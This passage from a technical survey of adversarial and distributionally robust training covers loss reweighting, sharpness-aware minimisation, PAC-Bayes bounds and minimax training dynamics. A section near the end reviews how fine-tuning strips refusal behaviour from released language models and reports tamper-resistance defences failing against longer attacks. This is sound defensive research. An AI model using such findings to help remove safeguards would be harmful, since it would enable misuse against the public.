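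The learned distribution was no stronger than PGD as an attack, since both left the PGD-trained network with about 50% accuracy. Its samples were more varied, though, with an average distance of 1.95 between perturbed versions of the same image, compared with 1.56 for PGD. Raising $\lambda$ generally improved robustness until $\lambda$ became too large, which also suggests that variety was the source of the gain. Most of the advantage disappeared when Dong and colleagues used a larger network, early stopping and a well-chosen weight decay for both methods. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was then 55.0% with the distribution and 54.2% without it.

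### When the model fits every training example

Large networks can often drive the loss close to zero on every training example, including those from rare groups. Once all the losses are equal, the tilted distribution is $p_0$, so the adversary no longer upweights any example. The model may still fail on new examples from a rare group, because it memorised the few it saw.

Reweighting examples during training need not help either. Suppose a linear model predicts $\theta\cdot x_i$, has more parameters than there are training examples, and minimises squared error by gradient descent from $\theta=0$. The gradient for each example is a multiple of its input $x_i$, so $\theta$ is always a weighted sum of the inputs, whatever weights the adversary chooses. Only one such sum fits all the labels exactly, so any adversary that lets training reach zero loss leads to the same model as ordinary training.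 The argument holds approximately for very wide networks when they behave almost like linear models during training, as they can.

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had found that group reweighting can overfit in this way. According to Fidon and colleagues, the method overcame known spurious correlations when combined with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network weights small. The regularisation must be strong enough to stop the model from fitting all the training data. Otherwise there is no trade-off between groups, and the adversary doesn't affect the outcome. Early stopping has the same effect because it ends training while the losses still differ. The results on film reviews support this, since stopping at the right time made the difference between 0% and 51% in the worst group.

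Fidon and colleagues needed no regularisation on the digit dataset with few threes. They take the 15-point gap as a sign that the two methods reach different optima. However, their method also converged faster, so ordinary training might have closed part of the gap with more time. The linear argument concerns only the solution that training eventually converges to, so a reweighted model can still be ahead throughout a real training run.

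### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example has a high loss because the model predicts its true label, so an adversary that weights examples only by their loss will emphasise it. The KL adversary's exponential weights make this problem severe. Suppose 99% of the examples have a loss of 0.1 and 1% are mislabelled and have a loss of 5. At $\lambda=1$, the KL adversary gives the mislabelled examples 58% of the probability. The χ² adversary, whose weights grow linearly with the loss, gives them only 6%.

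Even the milder penalties can reduce accuracy and make training unstable. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They used the χ² penalty and conditional value at risk, which averages the loss over the share of the data where it is highest. Both gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and in the worst-performing demographic group, and accuracy fluctuated during training. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser was working properly.

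To test whether outliers were the cause, Zhai and colleagues removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under ordinary training, retrained, and repeated this five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods became accurate and stable. This alone is weak evidence, because the procedure removes the examples that a robust method emphasises, whether or not their labels are wrong. More convincingly, when they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, the robust methods became unstable again, while ordinary training performed almost as well as before.

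Their remedy is an algorithm that trims a fixed share of each batch, removing the examples with the highest losses, and lets the adversary reweight the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the original COMPAS data. The user has to guess the share of outliers, and the guess should not be too low. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the algorithm for having no convergence guarantee and gives an example where it fails at the basic task of estimating a mean from data with outliers.

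Trimming, like any algorithm that uses only losses, cannot distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones with the same loss. In the example with 1% mislabelled data, trimming 1% of the examples solves the problem. But if that 1% were a rare group with correct labels and the same loss of 5, trimming would delete the group that the defender wanted to protect.

An adversary network can do better because it also uses the inputs. Random labelling errors have no pattern for it to learn, but a rare group usually does. Michel and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in the film reviews with random ones. Average accuracy fell by about 20 points with one weight per example and about 5 points with the learned ratio. With 50% random labels, every method was at chance. Errors that follow a pattern, such as those of an annotator who misreads every sarcastic review, would presumably mislead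 the network too.

### Reweighting parts of a language model's answers

Recent work applies the same weights to language models. WARDEN does this for harmful prompts, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) does it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that score highly under a reward learned from people's preferences. Despite the paper's title, its adversary reweights short passages rather than single tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The method divides each answer at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 5%, on the theory that such tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. Each passage has at least 16 tokens, and each answer has at most eight passages.

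Under proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the loss of a passage is the average of its token losses. At the start of each update, a token's loss is minus its advantage, which estimates how much better the token was than the model's usual choice. High-loss passages are the ones that turned out worse than expected, so the adversary makes the model learn more from its mistakes. The KL budget is 0.01, and the algorithm solves for $\lambda$ in every batch of 256 answers. The adversary is weak, because if half the passages shared one high loss and the other half one low loss, it could raise the high-loss half only from 50% to 57% of the probability.

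The table compares the KL version with the same training without an adversary. The mathematics and science tests used Llama-3-8B, and the programming tests used Qwen3-8B. All numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Without adversary | With KL adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 18.0 | 18.8 |
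| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| MBPP, basic Python | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, competitive programming | 37.8 | 40.5 |

A χ² version scored higher than the KL version on MATH-500, at 22.4%. The KL version's largest gain, on MBPP, is weak evidence of robustness, because the adversary mostly restored ability that the comparison method had lost. Simple supervised training on the same data reached 69.4% on this test. Splitting answers into passages made little difference to the KL version. With one weight per whole answer, its scores were 0.5 points lower on GSM8K and 0.2 points lower on MATH-500.

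Each number comes from a single training run. In the mathematics experiments, the robust runs generated twice as many answers per round as the comparison run and started with half the penalty for moving away from the original model. These differences may account for part of the four-point gain on GSM8K. The adversary added about 17% to the training time.

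## An adversary that changes the model's own weights

A network can fail because its weights have changed, even if its inputs and training data have not. Storing the weights with fewer digits changes them slightly, and further training by someone who has downloaded the model can change them a great deal. In this version of the game, the adversary adds a shift $v$ to the model's parameters and chooses the distribution of that shift:

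$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim q}\big[L(\theta+v)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad p_0=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $L$ is the average training loss. The reference distribution adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, so the perturbed networks are centred on the current one. The adversary has no network of its own, unlike in games where it chooses a distribution over separate adversary networks.

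Most researchers who train against small shifts in the weights want better accuracy on new data, not protection from an attacker. They look for flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights move a little, rather than sharp minima, where it rises quickly. Networks at flat minima often do better on new data, though there are clear exceptions.

### The best response to Gaussian noise

For small shifts the loss is nearly linear, $L(\theta+v)\approx L(\theta)+g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient at the current weights. The tilt multiplies the Gaussian density by $e^{g\cdot v/\lambda}$. Completing the square gives

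$$e^{-\|v\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,e^{g\cdot v/\lambda}\;\propto\;e^{-\|v-\sigma^2 g/\lambda\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The best response is therefore the same Gaussian, moved by $\sigma^2 g/\lambda$ in the direction of the gradient. Its spread does not change.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. With a KL budget $\varepsilon$, the adversary can thus move the centre by

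$$\rho=\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

and the worst expected loss is $L(\theta)+\rho\|g\|$. The size of the gradient affects only the matching price, $\lambda=\sigma\|g\|/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Under a fixed price, the move has length $\sigma^2\|g\|/\lambda$ and shrinks along with the gradient, so the adversary again weakens as training progresses.

Suppose a network has ten million weights, $\sigma=0.01$ and $\rho=0.05$. The budget is then 12.5. A random draw of the noise is about 32 long, more than 600 times as long as the adversary's move, but its component along the gradient is typically only 0.01. Random noise therefore barely moves the weights in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Making the noise as short as the move would require $\sigma\approx0.000016$ and a budget of five million.

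### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method of this kind leaves out the noise and looks for the single worst shift within a radius $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;L(\theta+v).$$

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed it under the name sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Each training step has four parts:

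1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights to $\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at the new point.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from part 3.

The move in part 2 is exactly the shift of the Gaussian's centre under a KL budget of $\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Each step needs two gradient computations, where ordinary training needs one. The method also ignores the effect of $\theta$ on the shift. Ignoring it would be correct if the shift were the true maximum, but is only an approximation for a shift found in a single step. When Foret and colleagues added the missing terms, the results got slightly worse.

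SAM produced large gains for such a small change. With a wide residual network and strong data augmentation, it reduced the error rate from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training with twice as many passes through the data and kept the better result.

A penalty can replace the radius here too. If the adversary can shift the Gaussian but not reshape it, the KL penalty for a shift of $v$ is $\lambda\|v\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, Möllenhoff and Khan (2022) proved that for every radius $\rho$ there is a $\sigma$ for which the penalty $\|v\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ gives the same solutions as the radius, provided that the worst shift uses the full radius and the strength of weight decay can be adjusted. They started from a Bayesian objective, which optimises a Gaussian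 over the model's weights with a KL penalty for departing from a prior. Replacing the expected loss with a particular upper bound turns the average over the Gaussian into SAM's maximum. They used this link to derive a version of SAM that learns a separate variance for each weight, which provides estimates of the model's uncertainty.

### Why the gradient from another point helps

Part 4 updates $\theta$ using a gradient computed at the shifted weights. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that this needs an explanation, because the gradient at a distant point can be irrelevant to the loss around $\theta$. They plotted the loss around networks during training and found that, from $\theta$, the gradient computed at the shifted point usually points more directly towards the highest-loss point in the neighbourhood than the gradient computed at $\theta$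 does. Stepping in the opposite direction therefore moves the model away from that high-loss point.

Let a loss with two weights have gradient $(1,1)$ at $\theta$ and curvature 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, and let $\rho=1$. Moving a distance of 1 along this gradient raises the loss by 4.16. At the shifted point the gradient is $(1.71,\,8.07)$, with a larger second component because of the larger curvature along that weight. Moving a distance of 1 from $\theta$ in the direction of the new gradient raises the loss by 5.99, close to the largest possible rise of 6.05.

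More ascent steps do not reliably help. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that a single step could miss most of the available increase in loss, sometimes achieving only a tenth of it, yet training with ten steps did not noticeably improve test error. Chen and Zhou's account explains this. A path of several steps can curve, so the gradient at its end may point towards the highest loss from there but not from $\theta$.

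Chen and Zhou's remedy, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions between the total displacement and the final gradient, then steps away from the direction with the highest loss. The best mixture of the two changes slowly, so XSAM rarely needs to repeat these measurements. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, training took 2.43 hours instead of 2.40. Chen and Zhou report better accuracy than SAM across models and datasets. A more accurate adversary can therefore improve the model, whereas with the learned example weights of Michel and colleagues, extra adversary steps made the model less robust.

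### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarially trained image models are much more accurate under attack on their training data than on test data. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* describes a network that was 84% accurate under attack on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% accurate on test images. With ordinary training, the gap stays below ten points. The gap widened during adversarial training as the loss became sharper in the weights, and methods that reduced the gap also gave flatter minima.

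Adversarial weight perturbation therefore adds a second adversary to the usual one:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i).$$

Each image gets its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but a single weight perturbation $v$ has to raise the loss on the whole batch. The algorithm first attacks the images, then shifts the weights by $v$ to increase the loss on the attacked images. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights and then removes the shift. One round of attacking the images and shifting the weights, with one weight step, is enough.

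The size of $v$ in each layer is limited to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. In many networks, one can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any output. With a fixed radius, the same function would therefore look flat or sharp depending on how its layers were scaled.

Flatness alone does not make a network robust. Among the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest minimum but not the best accuracy under attack, because it ended training when accuracy on attacked training images was only about 60%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations slightly improved the best accuracy reached during training, while large ones reduced it considerably. A network has limited capacity, and resisting large changes to its weights leaves less of it for resisting changes to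 the images. Most of the benefit of weight perturbation came from preventing the late decline in test accuracy known as robust overfitting.

Defending against weight attacks as a goal in itself is harder. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) found that training networks directly against a multi-step gradient attack on their weights did not make them robust to such attacks.

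### Many perturbed copies instead of one

SAM reacts to one bad neighbour and ignores the others. Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2024), in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, restore the distribution. They minimise the log-sum-exp loss over weight shifts, usually with a uniform reference distribution on the ball of radius $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_0}\Big[e^{L(\theta+v)/\lambda}\Big].$$

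This loss lies between the average over the ball and SAM's maximum. Li and colleagues prove that the bound on how quickly the gradient can change is proportional to $1/\lambda$, so a moderate $\lambda$ makes the objective easier to minimise than SAM's.

The log-sum-exp loss also penalises curvature at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and the linear formula predicts no shift. With Gaussian noise and curvature $h$ in some direction, that direction adds

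$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{\sigma^2h}{\lambda}\Big)$$

to the loss, as long as $\lambda>\sigma^2h$. The largest curvature that Li and colleagues measured was 342 after ordinary training, 233 after SAM and 141 after their own method with $\lambda=0.05$. At this $\lambda$ and $\sigma=0.01$, a curvature of 342 would add 0.029 and a curvature of 141 would add 0.008. The sharper direction is 2.4 times as curved but costs 3.5 times as much. If $\lambda$ fell below $\sigma^2h$, the average would be infinite for an exactly quadratic loss, which is one reason to confine the shifts to a ball.

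The average is difficult to estimate because random shifts rarely reach high losses, and even using many more shifts gave worse accuracy than a directed search. The algorithm therefore starts three or five copies of the network at random nearby points, moves each by $\rho$ along its own gradient, and averages the gradients at the new points with weights that grow exponentially with the loss. The copies do not follow the tilted distribution exactly, because a proper sampler would need many more gradient computations.

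The table gives test accuracy in percent. The fourth column lets SAM train for as long as the tilted method.

| Task | Ordinary training | SAM | SAM, equal time | Tilted SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 71.4 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 73.2 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, ResNet-18 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Photographs of textures, vision transformer | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
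| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 73.2 | 73.6 |

Given equal time, giving the adversary a distribution adds 0.3 to 0.8 points over SAM. On Tiny ImageNet, a variant of SAM that starts its ascent from a random nearby point does just as well. The distribution therefore adds only a little to the benefit of having an adversary at all.

In *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023) let both players choose distributions over weights. The model can be a single network, an ensemble, or a Bayesian neural network with a Gaussian over each weight. The adversary can move each network's weights by at most $\rho$ and receives an entropy bonus like the one in the image attacks of Dong and colleagues, so its best response around each network is the tilted distribution on the ball of radius $\rho$. With a single network and no entropy bonus, the method reduces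 to SAM.

For a single network, the algorithm makes several copies and, for each copy, randomly splits the batch into two halves. Each copy takes a step of length $\rho$ along the gradient of the loss on one half, then another along the gradient of the loss on the other half, with some noise added after each step. The algorithm then updates the original network using the average of the copies' gradients. For an ensemble, it repeats this for every member, and for a Bayesian network, it shifts the means of the Gaussians.

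Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy and uncertainty estimates. But the algorithm follows their formula only loosely, because two steps can move a copy as far as $2\rho$ from the centre even before the noise is added. The improvements may come as much from the variety of the copies as from the exponential tilt.

### What PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee

The usual theoretical argument for flat minima is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits how much worse a network with random weights can do on new data than on its training data. Let $R(w)$ be the expected loss of weights $w$ on new data and $L(w)$ the loss on $n$ independent training examples, with every loss between 0 and 1. Fix a distribution $p$ over weights before seeing the data. The formula for the KL adversary's best payoff, applied to $\beta(R-L)$ for some number $\beta>0$, says that for every distribution $q$

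$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[R-L]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta(R-L)}\big].$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. Because $p$ does not depend on the data, standard inequalities (Hoeffding's and Markov's) show that this term is at most $\beta^2/(8n)+\log20$ with a probability of at least 95%. Dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[L]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log20}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{8n}.$$

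The bound holds for all $q$ at once, so it still applies when $q$ depends on the training data. If $q$ is a Gaussian centred at $\theta$ with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and $p$ is the same Gaussian centred at zero, the divergence is $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. At a flat minimum, $\sigma$ can be larger without much increase in training loss, and a larger $\sigma$ reduces the divergence.

The KL term in this bound limits the *model's* choice of distribution, not the adversary's as in the adversarial game. Both the bound and the game contain the term $\mathbb{E}_q[L]$, the average training loss under noise. The log-sum-exp loss over the same noise is never lower than this average, so reducing the log-sum-exp loss lowers an upper bound on the average.

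For large networks the guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With 50,000 examples and the best possible $\beta$, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires a divergence below about 1,000. A network with ten million weights of typical size 0.016 has $\|\theta\|\approx50$, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.1, about 70 times the typical weight. Noise that large would destroy the network. Centring $p$ on the initial weights helps if training moves them only a short way. Even then, the bound applies only to the average over noise and new data from the same source, not to the worst shift or a deliberate attack.

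Foret and colleagues derived their bound for random noise and then replaced the average with the maximum over a ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion object that this replacement only weakens the bound, so it cannot explain why worst-case shifts work better than random ones. In their experiments, random shifts and a single worst-case shift for the whole training set barely improved test error, while a separate worst-case shift for each batch of 128 examples improved it substantially. That last adversary is the strongest of the three, since it can adapt to every batch, and its bound is the loosest.

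They also found flatter minima with worse test error. SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum than ordinary training with batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.8% compared with 6.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% compared with 25.1% on CIFAR-100. The evidence that SAM improves accuracy is strong, but flatness can explain at most part of the improvement.

### When the adversary fine-tunes a released model

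Some companies publish the weights of their language models. Anyone can then continue training such a model, and a fairly short run on harmful examples can remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The developer has to commit to the weights first, and the attacker chooses the training run afterwards. Tamper-resistant training is a minimax problem over such runs:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\;L_{\text{safe}}\big(U_a(\theta)\big)+c\,L_{\text{cap}}(\theta).$$

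Here $a$ is a fine-tuning run, including its data, settings and length, and $U_a(\theta)$ is the resulting weights. $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, and $c$ sets the balance between them. Instead of using a KL penalty, the defences below limit the adversary to a set $\mathcal A$ of simulated runs, so they don't train against runs outside it. A KL penalty would have the same weakness, because the adversary would never choose a run that its reference distribution excludes.

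The inner loop copies the current weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for $K$ steps and measures the copy's safety loss. The defender needs the gradient of this loss with respect to the *original* weights. If the attack uses plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the exact gradient contains a product of $K$ matrices $I-\eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the attack's loss at step $t$. Most methods avoid this product by computing the gradient at the attacked copy and applying it to the original weights, as SAM does.

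Even with the shortcut, each defence update needs $K$ attack steps. A defence with 15,000 updates and 300 attack steps per update would take 4.5 million attack steps. TAR, a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, builds a new attack of several steps for every update, so it takes too much compute when the attacks get longer.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reduces this computation with a method called PATCHER. It runs one simulated attack of 300 steps, stores the total change in the weights, and adds this change to the model in each of the next 1,000 defence updates. The defence loss is the average of the safety loss with and without the change. Fifteen such rounds need only 4,500 attack steps. Training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long when attack and defence ran in parallel on separate processors.

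The test attack fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps. When the attack's harmful examples came from the same source as those used in PATCHER's training, 18% of harmful requests in one benchmark succeeded against PATCHER, compared with 56% after ordinary safety training. With two other sources, the rates were 37% instead of 70%, and 71% instead of 76%. PATCHER helps greatly against familiar attacks, but it can lose most of its effect when the attacker's data differ from the defender's. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison, with 91% of harmful requests succeeding in the first test.

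### Short simulated attacks and long real ones

A simulated attack that is shorter than the real one gives the defender the wrong gradient. For small learning rates, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* bounds the relative error by approximately

$$\eta\,\big[M_-\,T_{\text{test}}+M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big],$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks, $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the attack and safety losses, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. Longer simulated attacks reduce the second term. The first term comes from the shortcut and remains even if the lengths match.

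PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, after which the gains diminished. The bound alone cannot explain this improvement, because against a 2,000-step attack, going from 50 to 300 steps reduces the mismatch only from 1,950 to 1,700. More likely, 300 steps are enough to find the main direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Reusing each attack for longer weakened the protection, with the attack success rate rising from 9% at 200 updates per attack to 18% at 1,000.

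Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined fifteen defences and found that each relies on limiting assumptions about the attacker. Some protect against weight changes within a fixed radius, as SAM does, or against a short simulated attack. Others scramble the model's internal representation of harmful material, or tie harmful ability to general ability so that an attack ruins the model. None of this constrains an attacker once the model is released, because the attacker can keep training.

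They tested six of these defences on four language models at three learning rates each, using the same fine-tuning attack for up to 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the attack left the model more harmful than it was at release. The usefulness of its answers to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

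One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA combines weight perturbations with extra attention to the examples on which the model does worst. With it, Zephyr-7B never scored above 0.07, but its score on general tests was already down to 0.43 before any attack, compared with 0.66 for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, which weakens the evidence for this exception but hardly affects the evidence for a pattern that appeared 72 times out of 72.

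A defence can pass a short test and fail a long one if it slows the attack without changing the weights the attack converges to. Suppose it flattens the loss so that each attack step covers only 0.1% of the remaining distance to harmful weights. The attacker has then covered 6% of the distance after 64 steps and 97% after 3,375 steps.

Besides the length of the attack, the attacker can choose the kind of tampering and its settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the worst case was above 0.74 for every model. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the defended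 model scored 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original.

The same study tuned two defences specifically against a weak attack of at most 64 steps. One of them, Booster, then reduced the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either defence got the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Zloczower and colleagues tested PATCHER, so it has not yet had an independent evaluation of this kind.

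### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which requires no adversary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and even the filter that used a trained classifier added less than 1% to the computation. Scores on unrelated tests did not fall.

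The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times as much as the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid those other defences, but the filtered models kept their resistance. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, whereas a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so the attacker only needs to remove the refusal.

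Filtering helps against harms that depend on specialised knowledge, but presumably does little against those that don't, such as abusive language. It also fails when the prompt contains the information, because the model can use it without having learned it in training. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

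## Why training both players by gradient steps is hard

An adversary that is a neural network usually learns its attack by gradient steps while the model is also learning. Each player's step changes the other's optimisation problem, and the pair can move steadily away from an equilibrium, even when each player has only one parameter.

### A game with one parameter each

Let the model choose a number $\theta$ and the adversary a number $\omega$, and let the loss be $\theta\omega$. The equilibrium is $\theta=\omega=0$, where neither player can change the loss by moving alone. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

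$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\omega_t,\qquad \omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+\eta\,\theta_t.$$

Squaring and adding the two equations cancels the cross terms:

$$\theta_{t+1}^2+\omega_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(\theta_t^2+\omega_t^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ per step. Each step is tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so it ends outside that circle. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives this calculation. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that simultaneous steps of any finite size diverge on unconstrained bilinear games, where the loss is linear in each player's parameters.

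A KL penalty can fix this. Suppose the adversary draws $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $\omega$ and variance 1, the reference distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is $\theta z$. The expected loss is then $\theta\omega$ and the KL divergence is $\omega^2/2$, so the payoff is

$$\theta\omega-\frac{\lambda}{2}\omega^2.$$

The model's step stays the same, and the adversary's becomes $\omega_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\omega_t+\eta\,\theta_t$. For $\lambda$ below 2 the players still spiral around the equilibrium, and in the long run the squared distance changes by a factor of

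$$1-\eta\lambda+\eta^2$$

per step. (This is the determinant of the update matrix, whose two eigenvalues are complex conjugates.) The penalty contributes $-\eta\lambda$ and the overshoot contributes $\eta^2$, so the game settles only if $\eta$ is smaller than $\lambda$.

With $\eta=0.1$ and no penalty, the factor is 1.01, and after 1,000 steps the players are 145 times as far from the equilibrium as they were at the start. At $\lambda=0.1$ the factor is exactly 1, so they circle the equilibrium forever. At $\lambda=0.2$ the factor is 0.99, and 1,000 steps reduce the distance to less than 1% of its initial value.

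A stronger adversary, one with a smaller $\lambda$, therefore needs smaller steps. The best step size is $\eta=\lambda/2$, which gives a factor of $1-\lambda^2/4$. Cutting the distance tenfold then takes about 460 steps at $\lambda=0.2$ and about 1,840 at $\lambda=0.1$, so halving $\lambda$ quadruples the training time.

If the adversary could compute its exact best response, $\omega=\theta/\lambda$, before every model step, the model would be minimising $\theta^2/(2\lambda)$. At $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, $\theta$ would halve at every step. But the curvature of this loss is $1/\lambda$, so the model would still overshoot and diverge if $\eta$ exceeded $2\lambda$.

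### Taking turns, looking ahead and averaging

The simplest remedy is to let the players alternate, so that the adversary responds to the model's new parameter. In the game above, this removes the $\eta^2$ term from the factor, which becomes $1-\eta\lambda$ as long as $\lambda+\eta<2$. Any positive penalty is then enough for convergence. Without a penalty, the players stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never converge.

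The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, takes a trial step, computes both gradients at the trial point, and applies them to the original point. Optimistic gradient descent gets a similar effect from one gradient computation per step. It uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which estimates the next gradient by repeating the last change. The table gives the number of steps each method needs to cut the distance tenfold at $\eta=0.1$.

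| Method | Gradients per player per step | No penalty | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | Diverges | Circles |
| Alternating | 1 | Circles | 460 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 460 | 230 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 450 | 230 |

Researchers have proved similar rankings for larger classes of games. For smooth games that are strongly convex for the model and strongly concave for the adversary, Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) proved in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that alternating steps need fewer iterations than simultaneous ones, and that alternating with extrapolated gradients matches the bound for extragradient with less computation. On bilinear games, *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) found that in most cases the alternating version of a method converges whenever the simultaneous version does, and usually faster. Simultaneous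 steps have the advantage that the two players can compute them in parallel. In random test games in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025), alternating steps with momentum converged faster than simultaneous ones with the same settings, and in two games the simultaneous steps diverged.

Averaging the steps helps when the players circle the equilibrium. In the game without a penalty, the average of all alternating steps so far approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/(\eta t)$, which at $\eta=0.1$ leaves at most about 2% of the initial distance after 1,000 steps. The average of simultaneous steps diverges, as do the steps themselves. Nan and Iyengar (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, extended the $1/T$ rate to two-player zero-sum games in which the players choose probabilities, provided that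 some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. Their numerical analysis suggests that the rate for simultaneous steps is only $1/\sqrt T$.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not generally average their play. In the left-right game, suppose a network goes left when its parameter is negative and right when it is positive. If training alternates between −1 and 1, the average parameter is 0, but a network with that parameter does not choose left and right with equal probability. Playing the average requires storing the old networks and choosing among them at random. Averaging parameters can still work when the networks are close together, as successive checkpoints of one language model are.

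### Games without a saddle point

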